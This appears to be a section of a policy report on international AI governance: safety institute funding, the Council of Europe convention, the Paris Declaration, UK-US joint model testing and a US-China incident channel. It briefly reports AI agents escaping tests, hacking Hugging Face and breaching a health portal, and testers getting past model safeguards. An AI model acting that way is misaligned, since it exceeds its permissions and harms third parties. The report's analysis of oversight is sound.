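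Alignment research is not among the four areas, although it directly raises the first risk. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This can make a model both safer and more capable, so a government might hesitate to fund similar advances that a rival could copy.

Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have co-written papers with colleagues in China more often than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

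### How the sums compare with developers' spending

In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. The British, American and Australian institutes together have about $103 million a year, less than 0.1% of that annual average.

The comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage, because testing a model costs far less than training one. Developers' spending on safety would be a better comparison, but they rarely publish it. The gap still affects hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector.

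Companies can also make public safety work depend on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British laboratory, which will use AI to detect biological threats, up to £200 million in credits for their models. That is three times the AI Security Institute's annual budget. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the laboratory can spend them only on the companies' services. A government that relies on such gifts may find it harder to confront the donors when its testers discover a serious flaw in their models.

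### Access, influence and reputation

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an Australian opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, attributes this access to the institute's funding. It says Britain could test Anthropic's Mythos early but Australia could not.

The American centre has also tested leading models, on a much smaller budget than the British institute's, so money cannot fully explain why developers give institutes access. Most of the developers are based in the United States, which gives them other reasons to cooperate with it. But funding does seem to affect what an institute can do with its access. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by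 the American centre. The British institute has no regulatory powers, so developers still decide whether to give it access.

Britain has also gained influence over methods, since it coordinates the network and members used its testing software, Inspect, in the first joint exercise. The evidence that it has gained in reputation is weaker. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the institute one of Britain's most credible contributions to international work on AI, but techUK represents technology companies and had lobbied for the extra funding.

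### When governments change

The British institute has survived a change of ruling party. A Conservative government founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the extra £120 million came after OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing. Rising concern about AI may therefore have protected the budget more than any earlier promise did.

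The American centre kept its budget but lost some of its independence. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus towards innovation and standards. According to Transformer, the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days in the job. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. American taxpayers still fund the tests, but other countries can no longer count on seeing the results.

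Obernolte's bill would establish the centre in law. He argued in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* that it would be unhealthy for every new administration to create a new agency. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress could still cut its funding. Unless the law also required publication, a president could continue to withhold the centre's findings from the rest of the world.

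## Agreements among many countries

An agreement among many countries needs the consent of every government that joins. Each new party extends the rules to more of the world, but it also brings objections that the drafters have to address. They can keep the most reluctant government by demanding less of everyone or making the text non-binding, or they can go ahead without that government.

### How the most reluctant party shapes the text

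Suppose, with invented numbers, that five states host all advanced AI development and are negotiating a common limit on it. The strictest limit state A would accept is 10 on a scale of strictness, while B would accept 8, C 5, D 3 and E 1. The more reluctant states host more of the development, with 5 percent in A, 10 in B, 15 in C, 30 in D and 40 in E. Multiplying the strictness of the limit by the share of development it covers gives a rough measure of what an agreement achieves.

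| Parties | Share covered | Strictest common limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 15% | 8 | 1.2 |
| A, B and C | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| A, B, C and D | 60% | 3 | 1.8 |
| All five | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

The best agreement leaves out E, which hosts more development than any other state. But D may not accept a limit of 3 while E is free to race. And if a single unrestrained developer can cause a disaster, an agreement that leaves out 40 percent of development may protect nobody.

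Making the limit legally binding can help or hurt, because states may comply more often but insist on a weaker limit in return. Suppose states would comply with a non-binding limit two times in three and a binding one nine times in ten. The binding version is then better only if states weaken the limit by no more than about a quarter.

Drafters can also let the parties take on different duties. If each of the five states kept to the strictest limit it would accept, the total effect would be 3.35, nearly twice that of the best common limit. But some of those states might have adopted their limits anyway, and an agreement that merely records those limits adds little. Downs and colleagues raised the same doubt about treaties that states find easy to keep.

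### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, chose a type of treaty called a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and lets states decide how to apply them. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces this choice to a 2020 study by one of the Council's committees. The committee thought that detailed rules might be premature and that rigid ones might obstruct innovation. It also expected more states to bind themselves if the duties were general.

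The negotiators knew from the start that the convention would be binding, so they bargained over how demanding it would be and how many countries would join. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found that many EU governments, including France and Germany, preferred a looser text with many parties to an ambitious one with few. They could accept a looser text because the EU's AI Act would hold them to stricter rules regardless. The United States, Canada, Japan and Britain also wanted flexibility.

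The published drafts show how this weakened the treaty. Early versions gave people specific rights, including the right to human review and the right to know that they were dealing with an AI system. Stoyanova found that the draft of July 2023 removed these rights and stopped regulating private companies directly. Under the final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), a state only has to "seek to ensure" that people know they are interacting with a machine, "as appropriate for the context".

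The convention still contains a substantial list of duties. Each party must:

- keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and protect elections and courts from its misuse;
- have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability;
- assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and require testing before first use "where appropriate";
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban;
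- give people whose rights an AI system may significantly affect a way to complain to an authority;
- set up an independent body to oversee compliance, and report to the other parties within two years of joining.

Most of these are duties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already meet the standard need not change anything. A conference of the parties can help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the text, but the convention creates no court of its own.

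How the treaty should treat private companies was one of the most contentious questions. The European Commission wanted it to cover them by default, with states free to opt out. American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, partly because Congress had not agreed on rules for the private sector. They wanted the treaty to cover other companies only in states that opted in, and Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

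The American position largely prevailed. A state must "address" the risks from other private companies, but it can either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the principles to private companies, as the EU will through the AI Act. Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures", without naming any.

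The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. Hoxtell reports that American officials hoped this would keep out countries that disrespect human rights, such as China, unless they accepted limits on their security services. But EU governments had insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty. The final text lets states exempt activities that protect national security, on the understanding that these respect international law, and it leaves out national defence altogether.

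It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that broke out of a developer's test and attacked a hospital might fall under that exception. The drafters evidently had other dangers in mind, though, because the preamble mentions discrimination, surveillance and censorship but not loss of control over advanced models.

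As of December 2026, the convention is not yet in force and binds nobody. The EU and twenty states have signed it. Fifteen of those states belong to the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and as of 23 October no other signatory had. Even if enough signatories had ratified the next day, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 February 2027.

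The drafters weakened the rules on companies partly to secure American participation, which may never come. The United States signed under President Biden, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under Trump. The weaker rules will stay in the text whether or not it ratifies. The one party that has ratified already had the AI Act in place, so ratifying required it to do little more.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests why others have been slow. Parliaments and ministries take time to approve a treaty. Some governments may also worry that the conference of the parties will gradually develop shared expectations that narrow their choices at home, particularly if competitors do not take on similar duties. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because signing gives a government a reputation for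 supporting human rights, while the institutions needed to make the treaty effective do not yet exist.

Fear of being locked in explains the delay less well, since a party can leave on three to four months' notice. In North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, the delay looks routine. The justice minister welcomed the treaty's flexibility, and Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports that the government will next analyse what ratification requires and align national law with the treaty.

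The AI convention's loose wording may prove useful later. Hoxtell points to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has remained relevant for decades and gained influence outside Europe, partly because its drafters did not tie it to particular technologies. Stoyanova argues that the AI convention's principles could guide the development of human rights law.

### Declarations from Bletchley to Paris

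Governments can avoid the wait for ratification by issuing a declaration. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed one at Bletchley Park in Britain. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and resolved to identify risks together and develop their own policies. None of them accepted a limit on development or a duty to test models, but the summit still led to practical work, including the International AI Safety Report.

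The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asked for more but attracted fewer governments. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it on 21 September 2026, citing AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. News reports often mention 22 countries, but *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the figure as 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both joined, as did the president of the European Commission.

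Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) summarises the Call's demands. Developers should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The Call is not binding and does not define those thresholds.

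The organisers made concessions to attract more governments. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), they chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Stubb personally favoured a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open so that doubts about the UN would not put governments off. Germany, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates were among those that joined. The United States, China, Britain and France did not join, although the Call remained open to them.

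Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, criticised the approach as too slow. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could hold developers liable now under existing laws. His argument is strongest for harms those laws already cover, such as computer break-ins. The laws help less with a dangerous model when no rule has yet been broken.

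France and Britain did sign the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the Call. Lists of its signatories differ. The Dutch government's list, published on 10 November, includes nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone; and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same day, leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but adds a tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

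The declaration's wording shows how much each promise demands. Signatories can fail to do what they "commit" to do, whereas to "recognise" something is only to state an opinion, which they can hold without acting on it. In this declaration, "where appropriate" mostly lets the party that made a promise judge when it applies.

| Wording | Who promises | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" | Developers | Having no means of shutting down a model they control, even in training |
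| "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" | Governments | Giving whistleblowers no such channel |
| "commit to disclose" capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Concealing a known risk, though the text sets no deadline or format |
| "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, support" independent evaluation | Developers | Very little, since developers can judge what is appropriate |
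| "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Governments | Nothing |
| recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | All signatories | Nothing |

Even the declaration's firmest commitments leave gaps. Developers must be able to shut down a model, but the declaration does not say when they should. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised, so this commitment requires nothing in a country without such standards.

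The clause on independent evaluation is especially weak. Under it, developers' support should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits no outside evaluators today could argue that it does not have to start. The companies also signed the text, which may explain the qualifications, since the drafters had to satisfy them as well as the governments that regulate them.

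CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that the declaration would never work without regulators to follow up. His objection concerns legal force and enforcement more than depth. A government could address much of it by writing the promises into its own law, without waiting for the other signatories.

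### The United Nations and Britain's proposed compact

Almost every state can take part in UN talks, but many UN bodies decide by consensus, which gives the most reluctant government great power. Cooperation on science has been easier for the UN. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) reports that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-backed group of experts, warned on 21 September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling". That summer, AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. The panel can publish such a warning without obliging any government to act.

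WAM (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call for Control and urged states to explore the institution it describes. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November he asked them to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. A year would be very fast for a treaty. The Council of Europe took about two years to negotiate its convention among a narrower group of mostly like-minded states, and two years later it is still not in force.

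Countries that disagree about whether an agreement should be binding can start negotiating its content first, as they did in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called for negotiations on a binding treaty. Two months later, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. They gave experts two years to draft a text but did not decide whether it would be binding. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Postponing the question kept both countries in the talks, but states may offer less if they do not know whether the result will bind them.

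Britain has proposed using a smaller forum, the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so it covers most advanced AI development with far fewer governments than the UN. But it also works by consensus, and Trump had rejected international control of AI only two months earlier. He would be most likely to sign a compact that left out anything resembling such control.

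The European Parliament wants a more demanding agreement. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that members voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an AI agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives different duties to states with and without nuclear weapons. An AI version could place heavier duties on the few countries that host frontier developers, but those countries would have to agree to them.

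### Small clubs and wide agreements

The United States did join a multilateral agreement on AI in November 2026. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 15 November that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The accord aims to protect the partners' technology from a rival, whereas most texts the United States has refused concern how governments or developers should behave.

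The accord suggests that the American government will work with a selected group when the purpose suits it, but it does not show that the United States would join a small safety agreement. The Paris Declaration also had nine governments on the Dutch list, several of them close American allies, and China was not among them. The United States still refused to sign. An agreement's requirements therefore seem to matter at least as much as its membership.

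Small clubs have clear advantages for some safety work. Governments that trust one another can share test results they would not show a rival, and a few like-minded states can agree on stricter rules. A club can also influence companies outside its borders if its market is large enough. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a US-based campaign group, wants every country to shut out AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A small country that did this alone would probably lose access to the models, but a developer would find it harder to abandon a group of rich countries.

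The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a more ambitious club, in which "bridge powers" would pool data, computing infrastructure and research to build advanced AI themselves, and try to attract leading researchers back home. If they succeeded, they would have more influence over safety standards than countries that only buy other people's models. But they would also add another competitor to the AI race, which could make restraint harder for everyone.

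The main argument for including many countries is that the danger crosses borders. An accident in a country outside an agreement can harm those inside it, and a developer that dislikes the agreement's rules may be able to move to a country that hasn't joined. Wide membership can also make rules more legitimate. Hoxtell criticises the Council of Europe's negotiations on this ground, because China, India and Russia were absent and few countries from the global South took part.

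An agreement can start with a few countries and admit others later, but its founding rules may make that difficult. Once the Council of Europe's convention is in force, a country outside the Council that did not help draft it will need the consent of every party to join. Every party must also accept an amendment before it takes effect, so each new party can veto later changes. Willing countries could more easily make separate agreements, and the preamble says that further instruments may supplement the convention.

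The number of signatures is a poor measure of breadth. Nearly every country supports UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but it does not oblige any of them to limit a frontier developer. Any group of willing countries can start sharing testing methods and incident reports, and each new member adds information. But a limit on the most dangerous development has to include the countries where it takes place, above all the United States and China. Neither has endorsed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration.

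## Agreements between two countries

Two governments negotiating alone need to satisfy only each other, so no third country can weaken the text. In 2024 the United States began testing AI models jointly with Britain, a close ally, under a non-binding memorandum. In 2026 it reached several loose understandings with China, its main rival, while rejecting any global scheme to control AI.

### What changes with two parties

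Two governments can build an agreement around what each has to offer. Britain has a large team of model testers, for example, and the United States has most of the leading developers. The drawback is the number of agreements needed to cover many countries. If every pair of members in the ten-member network of safety institutes had its own agreement, there would be 45. If the other nine members dealt only with the United States, there would be nine.

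Secrets are easier to keep between two countries than among many. If each government that receives a confidential test result has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it, sharing the result with nine partners instead of one raises the risk of a leak from 5 percent to about 37 percent. With nine partners, it is also harder to work out who leaked it.

A government can also respond directly to a breach. If Britain stopped sharing its results, the United States could withhold its own without hurting anyone else. In a larger group, withholding results would also punish the members that had complied, and each member might wait for another to act. But a weak state that deals alone with a strong one may have no effective way to retaliate.

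That imbalance may be why a strong state prefers to deal with its partners separately. In *Powerplay* (2010), the political scientist Victor Cha argues that the United States defended Europe through one large alliance but relied on separate treaties with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan because American officials wanted to restrain these three partners as well as protect them. They feared that Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan would start wars to reunify their countries. In June 1953 Rhee released about 25,000 prisoners of war to try to wreck the talks on ending the Korean War. The United States gave him a defence treaty that autumn, but South Korea agreed to leave its forces under the control of the American-led UN Command. With Japan, American officials wanted to steer the recovery of a former great power.

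In Snyder's terms, the United States reduced its risk of entrapment by making each partner depend on it alone. Cha thinks the United States would have had less control in a single alliance, where the smaller members could have worked together against its wishes.

In *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein offer another possible explanation for the same treaties. They argue that American officials saw Europeans as members of their own community but saw Asians as alien and in some ways inferior, and so did not want to share an institution with them. Cha's explanation is most convincing for Taiwan and South Korea, where the officials were worried about two particular leaders, Chiang and Rhee. It works less well for Asia as a whole, because the United States joined a multilateral pact for Southeast Asia in 1954, although neither Taiwan nor South Korea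 belonged to it.

Cha's point about leverage is more relevant to British and American work on model testing than fear of a reckless partner, as Britain found when the two governments negotiated a broader technology deal. Fear of a reckless partner explains little here because Britain is unlikely to draw the United States into a war over AI.

### Britain and the United States

On 1 April 2024, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding between their safety institutes. They planned to develop common tests, share information about risks, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The memorandum took effect immediately.

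The institutes soon went beyond that minimum. They tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them, and published joint reports in November and December 2024. The tests measured the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers gave o1 a set of 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 45 percent of them, compared with 35 percent for the best other model they tested. They also got around Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

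Each institute ran many of its own tests, which made it less likely that a single mistake would mislead both governments. But neither could block a release, and both cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

The practical work continued after the American administration changed. In 2025 both bodies, by then under new names, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The American centre found two security flaws. By combining them with another trick, an attacker could take control of systems the agent was using about 50 percent of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse.

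Public reporting was less durable. In June 2026 the administration banned publication of the American centre's assessments, which also ruled out joint reports like those of 2024. The memorandum gave Britain no legal means to object. A treaty might have helped, but only if it had required publication.

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to the United Kingdom, the British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, another non-binding memorandum. It covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and provided for a partnership between the two countries' AI testing bodies. The following month, the United States signed similar but separate deals with Japan and South Korea. This resembles the pattern of alliances that Cha describes.

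The British deal was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade agreement. The United States suspended it in December 2025, frustrated over trade issues including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. The 2024 memorandum covered only AI safety and had no link to trade, so the United States had less opportunity to use testing as a bargaining chip.

### The United States and China before Shenzhen

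American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. It was not a treaty and provided no way to check compliance. The United States had adopted the same policy in 2022, so it did not have to change anything, but China had not publicly taken this position before.

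After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* notes that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. But their published accounts of what the summit had achieved differed. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, finds that the United States emphasised deals while China emphasised a doctrine for the relationship, and she calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

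The dialogue on AI between China and the United States began in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages US relations with China, had set it up with Vice Premier He Lifeng. This arrangement gave the dialogue senior backing and an existing schedule, but it also meant that a trade dispute could interrupt it.

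After the Washington summit of 23–25 September, each government published its own list of outcomes. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times), with the Chinese wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
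|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" and mentions no such agreement |

The two texts contain little of substance, but they agree on almost all of it. On terminology, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry saying it "respects the US side's wording", which does not mean that China has adopted that wording.

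The governments seemed to want different things from the dialogue. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) summarises China's account of the talks, in which Xi proposed that the two sides jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the UN should have the central role. Trump had rejected global control of AI at the UN that same week. A two-party dialogue suited both governments because China could present it as a step towards wider rules and the United States could use it without accepting such rules.

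### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

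China's account, as published by its embassy in Sierra Leone in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), is less specific. In it, Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication, prevent the security risks of AI and keep it "always under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The account presents these as each president's remarks rather than as an agreement. It does not mention guardrails, military uses of AI or the incident channel. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared after the meeting.

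The two most striking outcomes come from interviews with American officials. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) cites an interview Trump gave to NBC. Despite the headline, the remarks it attributes to him show only that both leaders thought some minimum guardrails would be good, and he added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On this evidence, the leaders shared an opinion but did not agree on any particular safeguard.

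Bessent described a more definite understanding to CNBC on 20 November. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said, more broadly, that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. A drone that chose its own target during an operation a general had ordered would satisfy the narrower version but violate the broader one.

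Even the narrower version covers more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An officer with ten seconds to approve an AI system's plan is "involved" but may not be exercising much judgment.

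The leaders could put sensitive commitments in writing when they wanted to. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, released a declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that the three countries also agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The military AI understanding may have come too late for a written text, or one side may have preferred to keep it vague. If China later denied the understanding, the United States would have only Bessent's word as evidence.

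It is unclear whether the AI exchange planned for November took place. It was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, and The Korea Times had read the September text as referring to their meeting in Shenzhen. If that conversation counts, the two sides kept to their schedule. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session between officials in the following days, and there is no public sign that the exchange of testing practices Bessent expected has begun.

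### Why the leader does not open up

In September, Trump told reporters why he did not want to share more with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He said the United States led by at least a year and possibly 18 months, and that China wanted to stop American progress.

This is a sensible reason not to share methods that would help China build better models, but a weaker reason not to share warnings. The United States could tell China that an AI agent had escaped from a test and broken into Chinese computers without revealing how the developer trained it. Testing practices are a harder case because, as Bucknall and colleagues observed, some can also make a model more capable. The United States also has some interest in making Chinese models safer, even if it never wants them to catch up, because a lead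 does not protect it from an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries' data centres that Chinese companies had been renting remotely. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

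Bessent was closely involved in both policies. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use. Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage risks with China while keeping its technological advantage.

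China may accept this arrangement for a while, since it loses nothing by receiving warnings. It has less reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he thought September's modest results might be near the most the relationship could bear.

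### Whether a channel can work without a defined trigger

Neither government's September text defines an "AI incident". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

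The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Their memorandum reserved the link for a "time of emergency" and left each government to decide what that meant. It was much more precise about the equipment, specifying a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. It also required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators then tested the link every hour.

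The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked when the two governments needed it. When war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to contact President Lyndon Johnson. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to explain their mission, so that the Soviet Union would not mistake them for American forces joining the war.

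In 1967 both leaders knew there was a war, so they did not need a rule for when to communicate. An AI incident may be much harder to detect. Australia's government did not learn until September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached its health data portal in June, according to Information Age. The American government cannot warn China about an incident that a developer has not reported to it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

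The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents, and in 1971 they agreed on some events that would require notice. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised immediate notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or interference that could create such a risk, and advance notice of missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. Many AI incidents are more like these events than like the 1967 war, because one side may know what happened while the other sees only the effects.

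The experts VOA interviewed suggested several triggers for AI. Triolo expected one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier but probably far more frequent warnings. The governments could use both kinds of trigger, with technical staff handling routine intrusions and passing the worst cases to their leaders.

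A defined trigger can also change whether a government warns at all. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. To use invented numbers, a warning would do the United States 4 units of harm through embarrassment and disclosed information. If it stays silent, there is a 5 percent chance that China will mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack and retaliate, doing the United States 50 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is 2.5 units, less than the harm from warning, so the United States says nothing, even though a warning might have helped the hospital.

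Now suppose the two governments have agreed that such a break-in requires an alert. If China later discovers that the United States knew and kept quiet, the United States loses 5 in credibility. With a 40 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss from staying silent rises by 2, to 4.5, and the United States is better off giving the warning. The agreement would have to be clear enough for both sides to recognise a failure to warn, but it would not have to be a treaty.

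Until then, the channel could help in a crisis that is already obvious to both governments. For example, China might see a large cyberattack coming from American servers and ask whether a person had ordered it. China would have to decide whether to believe the answer, since a government that had attacked deliberately could also blame a runaway AI agent. The developer's logs could make the explanation more believable, but American officials would probably hesitate to share them with a rival.

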